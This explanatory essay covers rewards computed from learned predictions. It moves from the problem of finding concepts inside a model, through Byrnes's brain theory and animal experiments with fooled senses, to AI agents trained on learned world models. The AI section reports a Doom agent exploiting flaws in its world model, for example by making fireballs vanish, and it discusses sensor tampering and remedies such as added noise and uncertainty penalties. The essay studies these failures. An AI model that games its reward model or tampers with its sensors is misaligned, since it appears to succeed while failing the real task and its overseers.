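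But a model might predict well without using our concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that makes long-term forecasts using principles about culture that never refer to individual people's beliefs or preferences. They worry most about messier cases, where people wouldn't recognise the model's internal categories as concepts. In 2021, they already saw a good deal inside large language models that nobody could interpret.

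Even if a model shares our concepts, a search for a simple, prominent quantity that matches the labels could find "what the camera will show" or "what a person would believe" instead of the truth. Those are natural concepts too, and the second is obviously useful to a model that learned from human writing. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* mentions a similar dispute about an earlier method that looked for logically consistent answers without using labels. Critics questioned whether that method finds knowledge or just the most prominent feature.

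The optimistic case therefore makes it more likely that the right quantity exists in the model and that people would recognise it. The designer still needs examples in which the right quantity and its rivals have different values, so that she can tell them apart. She can stage some of these examples with screens and fake diamonds, but not ones that depend on a trick nobody has thought of.

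## How might the brain compute reward from learned predictions?

Steven Byrnes hypothesizes that innate circuits in the brain compute reward from both learned predictions and signals from the body that don't pass through the learned model. If he is right, the brain is a working example of reward based partly on predictions.

The brain would need to solve a problem much like the one facing the designers of the SmartVault, who had to find which part of an unlabelled model represented the diamond. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. He learned the concept of an admired scientist during his life, so his genes can't specify which neurons represent it, yet the concept affects what he finds rewarding.

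### From a thought to a reward

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a world model from experience. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists largely of genetically specified circuits. It also processes some sensory information itself. Taste and pain signals reach it directly, and its superior colliculus detects movement, faces and threats without help from the visual cortex.

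In the latest version of his account, a thought leads to a reward in four steps:

1. The cortex produces a thought. Byrnes uses the word for whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, including perceiving, remembering and planning. The thought might be "I'm going to eat this salty cracker".
2. Thought assessors turn the thought into a list of numbers, which Byrnes calls a scorecard. Each assessor is a learned predictor of one signal that the Steering Subsystem handles, such as a salty taste, goosebumps or crying. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them.
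3. The Steering Subsystem combines these numbers with what it detects directly, for instance that the body is short of salt.
4. It sends out *valence*, a signal of how good or bad the thought is overall. Positive valence keeps the thought going and lets it control behaviour, while negative valence clears it away to make room for another. The Steering Subsystem also sends each assessor a training signal that shows what it should have predicted.

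Valence works like a reward when the cracker is in the mouth, but more like the output of a value function when the cracker is still on the plate, because it then reflects an expectation. One of the assessors predicts valence itself.

On this account, when salt reaches the tongue, the Steering Subsystem detects it, and the salt assessor learns to respond to whichever neurons were active just beforehand. No gene therefore has to identify the neurons for "cracker". Byrnes gives the example of kittens shivering in the cold rain. The neurons that represent them are part of his world model, but thinking of the kittens can bring him to tears because his crying assessor has learned to respond to those neurons.

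A thought assessor resembles the probes that researchers train to read facts from inside a neural network. Unlike most probes, it keeps learning throughout life, so it can adjust when the world model changes. But it shares their main weakness, because its most reliable training signals come from cases that the innate senses can check, and it has to generalise from these to everything else.

### Partially grounded reward

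In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes proposes a "partially grounded" reward, which mixes learned information with measurements that don't depend on learning. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward comes entirely from the world. The agent's prediction of reward is entirely learned in both cases.

A toy formula shows how the two could combine:

*r* = *p* × *n*

Here *p* is the learned probability that salt is coming, and *n* is the body's need for salt, from −1 (far too much) to 1 (a severe shortage). Suppose a woman reaching for a cracker is 90% sure that she is about to taste salt. With the same prediction, her reward is 0.9 if *n* is 1, and −0.45 if she has just had a salty meal and *n* is −0.5. A false belief that salt is coming could raise *p*, but it wouldn't change *n*.

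Byrnes thinks this might also be a good design for AI. He expects that an AI system with a brain-like design would need many rewards per second, and that human feedback would be too rare and expensive to supply them all. A purely learned reward could be that frequent, but it would be only as accurate as the learned model. Partial grounding is a compromise between the two. It might also let people change an AI system's motives quickly by changing the simple rule that combines the predictions. But Byrnes says he has no specific plan for what the assessors in such a system should predict.

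### When a prediction trains itself

The Steering Subsystem often has no direct evidence about whether a prediction is right. Byrnes proposes that it then accepts the assessor's output and sends the same number back as the training signal, which he calls *defer-to-predictor mode*. When it does have evidence, it can switch to *override mode*, where it ignores the assessor's output and sends back its own value.

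His main example is digestion, which works better if the body starts making enzymes before food arrives. Most of the time, the assessor's output sets how much enzyme the body makes. If food arrives and there are too few enzymes, the Steering Subsystem overrides the assessor and increases production. It also overrides the assessor to stop production that has gone on for a long time without food arriving. With enough experience, the assessor learns to predict the next override, even several minutes ahead.

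Suppose an assessor predicts fear at 0.9, and each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the training signal. While the system defers to the prediction, the signal equals the prediction, so the prediction stays at 0.9 as long as the situation doesn't change. If the system keeps overriding the prediction with a signal of 0, the prediction falls to 0.81 after one update and to 0.9 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.11, after twenty.

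Byrnes takes a real example from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights at school. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He stayed terrified for about fifteen minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared, and he later enjoyed working on ladders. Byrnes suggests that the unchanging view from the ladder kept producing the same prediction of fear, and that the Steering Subsystem deferred to that prediction until an innate circuit overrode it because nothing was happening. The story fits the model well, but it is one man's memory, and other theories of fear could also explain it.

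An assessor can also learn without an override if the situation changes. Suppose a woman is frightened by a dark shape on her bedroom wall, then turns on the light and sees it is a coat hook. Her fear prediction drops from 0.9 to 0.05, and the new prediction becomes the training signal for the old one. This is temporal-difference learning applied to fear instead of reward. It lets better knowledge correct a false prediction, but doesn't help if the newer knowledge is also wrong.

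Byrnes expects a real brain to blend the two modes. If the training signal were 20% direct evidence of safety and 80% the assessor's own output, each update would move the fear prediction only 2% of the way to zero, and the prediction would still be about 0.60 after twenty updates. He says he has worked through the circuit in his head but not simulated it.

### The spider you can't see

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why a brain might compute reward from predictions. Evolution can produce a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but not one that directly detects a nearby spider that is out of sight, because only the learned world model contains that information.

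The table compares two possible penalties for a person who sees a spider and then either closes her eyes or carries the spider outside. The numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Penalty for seeing a spider | Penalty for predicting that a spider is near |
|---|---|---|
| The spider is in view | −1 | −1 |
| Her eyes are closed and the spider is still there | 0 | −0.9 |
| She has carried the spider outside | 0 | −0.05 |

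If the penalty depends on seeing the spider, she can avoid it by closing her eyes, a mild form of sensor tampering, just as well as by getting rid of the spider. She might still feel uneasy at first, because an unseen spider resembles a seen one and her value function would carry over some of the dread. But no penalty would follow, so she would eventually learn that closing her eyes makes things fine. If the penalty depends on the prediction, closing her eyes brings little relief, and she has a reason to deal with the spider.

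This protection depends on the Steering Subsystem deferring to the learned prediction at the right times. When her eyes are closed, the innate detector finds no spider. If the system treated that as evidence of safety, it would override the prediction with 0, and closing her eyes would come to reduce her fear even with the spider still there. To prevent this, the system has to treat a lack of evidence differently from evidence that the spider has gone.

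However, deferring also preserves false predictions. A child who wrongly believes there is a spider under his bed may be too frightened to look, so he never gets the evidence that would correct him. A time limit like the one Byrnes suggests for the ladder would eventually calm the child. But it would also calm someone lying with her eyes shut next to a real spider, and might teach her that hiding works.

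### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Byrnes regards an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), of the University of Michigan, as an example of reward from a learned prediction. The rats in the experiment had never been deprived of salt. In a test cage, a small stick came out of the wall and a sound played for eight seconds. The stick then went back in, and a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats were disgusted and soon learned to dislike the stick. One stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

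Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two chemicals that produce the feeling of severe salt deprivation. When the stick next appeared, without the spray, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had never tasted strong salt while they needed it, and the stick had only led to something unpleasant.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the rats' assessors predicted salt both before and after the injection, and that only the Steering Subsystem's response to the prediction changed. In the toy formula, *p* stays at 0.9 while *n* goes from −1 to 1, so the reward goes from −0.9 to 0.9 without any new learning. The valence assessor would still have predicted something bad, because the rats had only had bad experiences with the salt, so the Steering Subsystem must have overridden it.

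He also gives a rival explanation, which he considers less likely but worth checking. The rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and some of their food was probably a little salty. They could have learned from this that salt is good when they need it, and generalised to the stick.

Alternatively, the rats may have planned. A rat that could imagine a mouthful of salt and apply its actual reward function to what it imagined would also approach the stick. Peter Dayan and Berridge discussed the result in 2014 in terms of "model-based" learning. Byrnes objects that this label covers both an innate rule about salt and planning with a learned model, which are very different.

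The rats' behaviour shows that the stick became attractive, but it doesn't show whether a learned prediction changed the reward itself or only how the brain compared its options.

Animals don't always adjust so quickly. In one experiment, thirsty rats did not favour the lever that had delivered sugar water unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suspects this is partly because predictions of bodily events fade within seconds if there is a delay or distraction, while predictions of valence can reach much further ahead.

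The psychologist Anthony Dickinson had an experience that fits this idea. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls.

Dickinson and a colleague also published a salt experiment in 1983. In simplified form, one door in a cage led to salt water and another to pure water. Pressing a lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the pure-water door for others. The other door opened on its own from time to time. The researchers later made the rats feel deprived of salt and disconnected the lever. The two groups pressed it equally often, although how much they pressed depended on their need for salt.

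Byrnes suggests that being in the cage was enough to trigger a prediction of salt, and that this prediction gave positive valence to whatever the rat was thinking of doing. The lever was an obvious thing to try. If so, a reward based on a prediction can encourage an action that does nothing to make the prediction come true.

### Reward from thought alone

If a prediction can produce reward, a thought alone may produce it, even when nothing has just happened in the outside world. Byrnes gives the example of realising that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, and feeling pleasure at that moment. He can also make himself laugh alone in bed by thinking of something funny. On his account, laughter triggers an override that makes valence positive. Memories can produce the predictions that cause laughter, so an override doesn't always mean that the Steering Subsystem has received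 a ground-truth signal.

Byrnes thinks imagined approval works similarly. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans may enjoy wearing a pair when she is alone, because she imagines how her friends would react. He describes this reward, which we sometimes call pride, as a "faint echo" of the reward from impressing someone in person. He wouldn't be surprised if some people turned their attention to it 10,000 times a day.

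With food, the body provides a check that stops people from settling for imagined rewards. Someone who only daydreams about lunch stays hungry. Because no food arrives, the Steering Subsystem eventually overrides the prediction, and the assessor learns that daydreams don't lead to meals.

The world model also limits what a person can believe. A woman at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba diving off Madagascar, but she can't make herself believe she is doing it. Imagining the dive and believing it is happening are different thoughts, so an assessor can learn to respond to them differently.

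These checks seem weaker for approval. The body can't measure other people's esteem the way it measures nutrients in the gut, and friends' faces and voices provide evidence only when the friends are there. Imagined approval is fainter than real approval, but that may not limit it enough. If an imagined compliment gives a reward of 0.01 and a real one gives 1, 10,000 imagined compliments give as much reward as 100 real ones.

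But Byrnes suspects that the brain's value function mostly predicts the next override rather than the sum of all future rewards. As evidence, he says he doesn't think of a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds as twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty. If he is right, a plan that leads to a real compliment could beat a daydream no matter how often the daydream could be repeated.

Imagined approval also depends on what a person believes about her friends. She will feel little pride in her jeans if she thinks her friends would hate them. She could still feel proud by persuading herself that they would approve, which would be a human form of model tampering.

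### Evidence and disagreement

The claim that innate circuits help control motivation has the best direct evidence of any part of the account. Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory that identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus involved in loneliness and the drive to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory found a hypothalamic circuit that combines an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if genes specify many specialised circuits there. None of this work shows that learned predictions feed into those circuits.

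Evidence from songbirds comes closer to supporting that claim. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the memorised song or further from it, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The reward signal therefore depends on both something the bird has learned and its social situation. But the bird can hear its own song, so the reward isn't based on a prediction about something it can't observe.

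Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This fits the idea that a brain can train many separate assessors, but doesn't show that the brain uses their outputs to compute reward.

Much less evidence supports the loop in which an assessor's output becomes its own training signal. Byrnes thinks most assessors are in the extended striatum, which includes part of the amygdala, but says he has no very solid evidence either way. He has revised the proposed anatomy several times and dropped one piece of supporting evidence after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw corrected him. The essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and suggests that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

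Other researchers dispute the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes lists where he thinks people stand, but warns that the list is a caricature. He expects Jeff Hawkins and Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, to support the premise. He expects strong disagreement from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind has specialised innate modules.

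If the critics are right, genes might connect reward directly to some concepts, such as "spider" or "friend", and the brain would need thought assessors less. It would still need a way to attach reward to concepts nobody is born with, such as an admired scientist.

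## What happens when an animal's senses are fooled?

When an animal sees food or tastes something sweet, its brain responds before its body has gained any nourishment. If none follows, signals from the stomach, gut and blood can correct the response. The correction can take from a minute to a couple of days, and the animal may still be drawn to the false cue afterwards.

Eating and drinking are a natural test of reward that depends partly on predictions, because taste provides an early estimate of what a meal will do for the body, and signals from the gut later show what it actually did. Researchers can create a mismatch between the two, for instance with a calorie-free sweetener, and see what the animal does.

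### Hunger neurons and the sight of food

AgRP neurons, found in the hypothalamus, become more active when an animal runs short of energy. Mice that have just eaten will eat voraciously if researchers switch these neurons on. Most scientists thought the neurons responded to hormones and nutrients in the blood, so their activity should fall gradually as a meal is digested.

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (2015), Chen, Lin and colleagues tested this by giving the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they are active and measuring the glow through an optical fibre. Ten mice went without food overnight and then received a pellet of chow. After five minutes the glow had fallen by 37%, and 96% of that drop came before the first bite.

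The size of the response depended on the food and on whether the mouse could get at it:

| What the hungry mouse received | Change in the glow of its hunger neurons |
|---|---|
| A rubber stopper | +5% after 5 minutes |
| Chow | −37% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | −54% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter it could see and smell but not reach | −39% after 2 minutes |
| Peanut butter it could only smell | −12% after 1 minute, gone within 8 minutes |

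Chow had no clear effect on mice that had already eaten, but peanut butter still lowered the glow by 24%.

When the researchers took the chow away after two minutes, the neurons became active again, but slowly. The time constant, roughly the time needed for 63% of a change, was 15 seconds when the food appeared and 258 seconds after it was gone. The neurons therefore took about 17 times as long to recover from the false signal as to respond to it.

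Chen and colleagues think AgRP neurons anticipate the effect of the coming meal, which would stop a mouse from searching once it has found food. The brain seems to make a prediction and correct it when the food doesn't arrive, much as in Byrnes's override mode. But AgRP neurons signal need, and the experiment didn't measure reward. The prediction may also be partly innate, because the mice responded to chocolate the first time they encountered it. Learning also contributed, since the time constant of the response to chocolate fell from 40 seconds to 17 over four trials.

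The glow is an average over many cells, so it could hide a minority that behave differently. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* avoids this problem by recording individual neurons electrically. It also found changes within minutes or even seconds of food cues.

Mice eat even after their hunger neurons have become less active. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because mice learn from experience that hunger returns if they find food and don't eat it. The neurons may also have a lasting effect. According to *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, activity in these cells before food is available can promote eating later.

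### Thirst neurons and the first sip

Drinking relieves thirst tens of minutes before the water changes the blood. To find out how, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues recorded neurons in the subfornical organ, a part of the brain that monitors the blood (*Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, 2016).

In thirsty mice, the activity of these neurons started to fall at the first lick and dropped sharply within a minute, although the blood was still unchanged after five minutes. The mice stopped drinking when the activity returned to its normal level. When the researchers silenced the neurons with light, dehydrated mice didn't drink, and they started drinking again about two minutes after the light went off.

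Thirst neurons were harder to fool than hunger neurons. They didn't respond to the sight of water, to a cue the mice had learned to associate with water, or to several hundred licks at an empty bottle. But dry, ice-cold metal in the mouth reduced their activity, while metal at room temperature did not. Zimmerman and colleagues think this may explain why thirsty rodents lick cold metal.

The researchers also injected mice with salt to make them thirsty, then offered them either water or a drink about twice as salty as blood. For the first minute or so, the neurons responded to both drinks in the same way. Their activity then rose again in the mice drinking salt water. The researchers suspect that a sensor in the oesophagus or stomach detects the salt, which would let the body correct the mistake long before it could be detected in the blood.

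Most of these recordings came from only five mice, and none of the experiments drained the water from the stomach. The experiments also do not show how the activity of thirst neurons affects reward. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* notes that researchers only partly understand how thirst makes water rewarding.

### When the calories never arrive

In *sham feeding*, a rat drinks sugar water, but a tube drains it from the stomach. *Effect of Diet on Preference and Intake of Sucrose in Obese Prone and Resistant Rats* describes one-hour sham-feeding sessions. The researchers checked that the tubes drained properly, because the rats could otherwise learn about the effects of sugar in the intestine.

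Although its stomach never fills, the rat at first drinks about as much as when the liquid stays in, according to *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet*. Its intake rises only in later sessions. The rat probably stops at first because similar drinks have filled it up before, and then learns that this one doesn't.

The correction makes the rat drink more of a liquid that does it no good. The rat no longer wrongly expects the liquid to fill it up, but it is still hungry and the sugar still tastes sweet.

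Correction can also be faster. In the same study, rats had a choice of rich foods after gastric bypass surgery, which changes how food passes through the gut. At the first meal they ate as much as rats that hadn't had the operation. They then didn't eat again for a long time, and one bad experience was apparently enough to make their later meals smaller.

Calorie-free sweeteners fool the tongue as well. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* reports on brainstem neurons that help suppress appetite. When mice licked sucralose, one such sweetener, these neurons responded about as strongly as they did to glucose. They didn't respond when the researchers put sucralose directly into the stomach.

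A mouse's gut can tell sugar from an artificial sweetener, and the mouse can learn from the difference. *Learning of food preferences* describes a 2020 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which mice had two bottles for 48 hours, one containing glucose and the other the sweetener acesulfame K. The mice drank similar amounts from both at first, but strongly preferred the glucose by the end.

Tan and colleagues traced this preference to brainstem neurons that respond to glucose in the intestine but not to the sweetener. The signal reaches them through the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that silencing this pathway stopped the mice from learning to prefer sugar but left their innate attraction to sweetness intact.

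The 48-hour test shows that mice come to value glucose more than the sweetener, but not whether the glucose became more attractive or the sweetener less so. The role of the vagus nerve is also in dispute. In several other studies, animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the nerve below the diaphragm, so the brain may have another source of information. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children* cautions that these animal experiments don't establish that the same signals determine what children choose to eat.

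### Nutrients without taste

The gut might also be able to produce a preference without the tongue's help. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (2008), de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues found that mice lacking the cellular machinery for tasting sweetness still learned to prefer sucrose based on its calories. According to *Tasteless Food Reward* (2008), a commentary in the same issue, the calories activated part of the brain's dopamine system.

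In a later experiment, described in *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, sweet-blind mice received sucrose on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. In the test afterwards, two control groups chose the sucrose side 70% and 79% of the time. A third group, in which the researchers had destroyed certain neurons in the hypothalamus, chose it 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. This suggests that the hypothalamus helps turn a signal from the gut into a reward, although the difference from one of the control groups was statistically weak.

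Other experiments suggest that nutrients are a weak reward without taste. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes studies in which rats could press a bar to deliver food straight into their stomachs. In some, the rats never learned to press it. In others they did, but took in only about 30% of the calories they would normally eat. Hungry rats walked slowly towards a place where milk would enter their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Some rats wouldn't work for either the stomach infusion or a taste of saccharin, another calorie-free sweetener, but learned to press the bar for the two together.

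*Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues, 2025) reports that glucose put into the intestine activated the frontal cortex immediately, through the vagus nerve and dopamine. If the gut signal is this fast, much of the delay in the 48-hour test may come from learning, because a mouse that drinks from two sweet bottles has to work out which one caused the later signal from its gut.

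### Reward as a predicted fall in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a mathematical account of how the mouth's estimate could produce a reward. They describe the state of the body, *H*, as a list of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar. Each quantity *h*ᵢ has an ideal level *h*ᵢ\*. The *drive* measures how far the body is from these ideals:

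*D*(*H*) = (Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The exponents *n* and *m* control how much worse a large shortage is than a small one. The reward is the fall in drive that the animal expects from what its mouth senses:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K̂*)

Here *K̂* is the estimated effect of the food on the body. The true effect is *K*, so the body moves to *H* + *K*.

Suppose a rat is 10 units short of energy and has no other needs. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square of the shortage. The rat takes a sip that tastes as though it contains 4 units. It expects the shortage to fall from 10 to 6, so the reward is 100 − 36 = 64.

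The table shows what happens when the rat takes three sips. For the last column, we assume that the rat halves its estimate after each sip because no calories reach its gut.

| Sip | Sugar | Sweetener, no correction | Sweetener, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 | 0 | 64 | 19 |
| Total | 96 | 192 | 119 |

If an animal never corrects its estimates, the sweetener gives it twice as much reward as sugar, because the sweetener never reduces the need that makes it rewarding. Tan's mice ended up preferring glucose, so something must have changed their estimates.

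Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its ideal state, provided it gives less weight to the future than to the present. But the result holds only if the estimate *K̂* is right on average, much as a robot's world model must account for the tape over its camera.

The formula can explain why animals like saccharin, and why food injected into a vein isn't rewarding. It also fits an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water, and researchers then replaced it with a yellow one. The group that got water in the mouth from the yellow key soon learned to peck it, but the group that got the same amount directly in the stomach didn't. In the model, water that bypasses the mouth has a *K̂* of zero, so it brings no reward. It still reduces thirst, and in related tests the total amount of water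 determined when the animals stopped, whichever route it took.

The formula doesn't explain the sweet-blind mice as well. If *K̂* comes only from the mouth, sucrose should give them little or no reward, yet they learned to prefer the place where they had drunk it. The gut would have to contribute to the estimate too. The thirst experiments are also a problem, because the formula uses the body's actual state, *H*, but the thirst neurons responded to water in the mouth before the blood changed. The brain's measure of need may therefore also be partly a prediction.

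To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus *T* for especially tasty food. The bonus doesn't depend on need. If the rat is already at its ideal level, eating 4 more units raises the drive from 0 to 16. With a bonus of 20, the reward is still 4, so the rat keeps eating. In their simulation, an agent with access to such food settles above its ideal level. They assumed the bonus to reproduce overeating and didn't measure it. If something like it exists, learning a food's true calorie content won't remove the bonus.

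### What the body cannot correct

The gut can be fooled too. Tan's mice also came to prefer MDG to the sweetener. MDG is a form of glucose that the intestine absorbs but the body can't burn for energy. Fructose does provide energy, but it doesn't activate the same pathway from the gut. *Dietary sugars* reports that in a 24-hour test, sweet-blind mice learned to prefer glucose but not fructose.

The gut's ground-truth signal comes from a sensor that detects certain molecules, which usually accompany nourishment in an animal's natural diet. This sensor can correct the tongue because different substances fool each of them. Saccharin tastes sweet but doesn't activate the gut sensor, while a substance that did both without being nourishing could fool both.

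A drug that acts directly on the reward circuit causes a different kind of error:

| What happens | What goes wrong | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse drinks a calorie-free sweetener | The tongue responds as it would to sugar | The gut detects no sugar |
| A rat drinks sugar that drains from its stomach | The tongue is right, but the expected fullness doesn't follow | The stomach stays empty |
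| A drug stimulates the reward circuit | The animal gets a reward without sensing or predicting any benefit | No false estimate of food exists for the gut to correct |

Keramati and Gutkin cite several studies of drugs that change how rewarding food is. Stimulating opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward circuit, makes animals eat more fatty food. Drugs that activate dopamine receptors can keep them eating long after they have met their energy needs. In people, drugs that block opioid receptors make tasty food less pleasant. These studies show that a drug can change the appeal of food even when the food and the body's needs stay the same, but not how an animal learns to seek out the drug itself.

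Researchers can also interfere with the need signal. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding*, switching on thirst neurons with light made mice drink even though they had plenty of water. They averaged 508 licks, compared with 3 in the control group.

In a simple learning model, repeated experience lowers an animal's estimate of a sweetener's reward and raises its estimate of a drug's. Suppose the animal initially expects a reward of 0.5 from each and, after every try, moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. If the gut's correction brings the sweetener's reward down to 0, the estimate falls to about 0.06 after twenty tries. If the drug produces a reward of 1 every time, the estimate rises to about 0.94. The animal gets better at predicting the drug's reward, even though the drug does nothing for the needs the reward system evolved to meet.

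## What happens when AI systems are trained on rewards from a learned model?

An AI system trained on a learned model's rewards often improves at the real task, but it also learns to do whatever the model wrongly rewards. Engineers have reduced this problem by adding noise to the model, penalising uncertain predictions and training the model on more failures. Few of the experiments let the agent tamper with its sensors, so they mainly show how agents respond to errors already in the model.

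Training on rewards from a learned model can mean two different practices. In the first, an engineer trains a *policy*, the learned rule that picks an agent's actions, inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts both what would happen and how much reward would follow. The agent takes no real actions while it learns. In the second, the engineer lets the agent act and reads its reward from the internal activity of a trained network, using probes like those used to look for a diamond inside a world model.

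### A game that was easier in the model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom without letting it practise in the real game. The agent has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent was about to die. A third network, with only 1,088 adjustable values, chose the moves, and an evolutionary search looked for the values that kept the agent alive longest in the predicted game. The agent's score during training therefore came entirely from a learned prediction of its survival.

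In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. If a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The world model had learned from random play, so it was unreliable in situations that random play seldom reached, and training led the agent into those situations. Ha and Schmidhuber add that the agent could read the world model's internal state, which made the model's flaws easier to exploit.

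Their remedy was to make the predicted game more random, using a setting called the temperature. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent survived almost to the end of the learned game but did slightly worse in the real game than an agent moving at random, which averaged 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it beat the top public leaderboard score of 820, but its scores varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556.

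The score at a temperature of 0.10 is weak evidence that the agent had learned to exploit the model. The monsters failed to shoot no matter what the agent did, so almost any behaviour earned a nearly perfect score. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation, because the agent's own movements made them vanish.

Noise helps because a trick that relies on one exact response from the model stops working when the response varies. With too much noise, the learned game becomes too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best setting, because the setting with the highest score in the learned game did worst in the real one.

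The agent in this experiment behaved in ways that its world model overrated, without tampering with the model or its sensors. An agent that scores future events with its current model has no reason to corrupt that model, but scoring events this way doesn't protect it from mistakes already in the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the Doom case, describes an agent in such an environment as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

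### Charging the agent for uncertainty

Another remedy is to lower the reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for *offline* learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Model errors are especially harmful in this setting because the agent can't find out that a plan fails by trying it in the world.

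Their agent maximises a penalised reward:

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ *u*(*s*, *a*)

Here *u* is an upper limit on the model's error when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and λ is the penalty for each unit of possible error.

The method works because the total error of a plan is the sum of its errors at each step. At any step, the model may predict a next state better than the true one and so overestimate the reward that follows. If λ*u* is at least as large as that overestimate at every step, the penalised total can't exceed the reward the agent would really get, so a plan with a high penalised score will also do well in the real world.

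Suppose a robot can choose between a familiar route, which the model values at 10 with a possible error of 1, and a new route, which it values at 14 with a possible error of 6. Subtracting the possible errors gives penalised scores of 9 and 8, so the robot takes the familiar route. This protects it if the new route is really worth 8, but if the model's estimates were right, the robot has given up 4 points.

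Yu and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. The policy their method finds can do worse than another policy by at most twice the other policy's total penalty. The factor of two arises because the model may undervalue the other policy by up to the size of the penalty, and the method then subtracts the penalty from that value. For a policy close to the one that produced the recordings, the model should be accurate and the penalty small, so the agent should do at least about as well as the behaviour it learned from. The guarantee is weaker in comparison with unfamiliar policies, because their penalties are larger.

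The theoretical penalty can be very large. If the reward at each step is at most 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, λ is 99 in one version of the theory. A possible error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities then reduces the reward by 0.99, almost all that is available at that step. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand. They also have no guaranteed limit on the model's error, so they train several models and use the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts.

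They compared their method with MBPO, the unpenalised method they built on. On 12 standard tests with simulated walking and hopping robots, the penalised agent had the higher average score in 11, though the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs. In one of the two tests that required new behaviour, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the agent had to make it run at a 30-degree angle. The penalised agent scored 2,531 and the unpenalised one 14. The best run in the recordings scored 2,312, so the penalty did not confine the agent to the behaviour in the recordings.

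The exception among the 12 tests was a hopping robot that learned from a mixture of expert and mediocre runs. It scored 24 with the penalty and 56 without it, while copying the recorded runs scored 112.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to policies for real robots. Other methods use a cut-off and discard imagined experience that the model seems unable to predict. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, explains that this cut-off is hard to set because a strict one discards useful experience and a loose one keeps states that the model predicts incorrectly.

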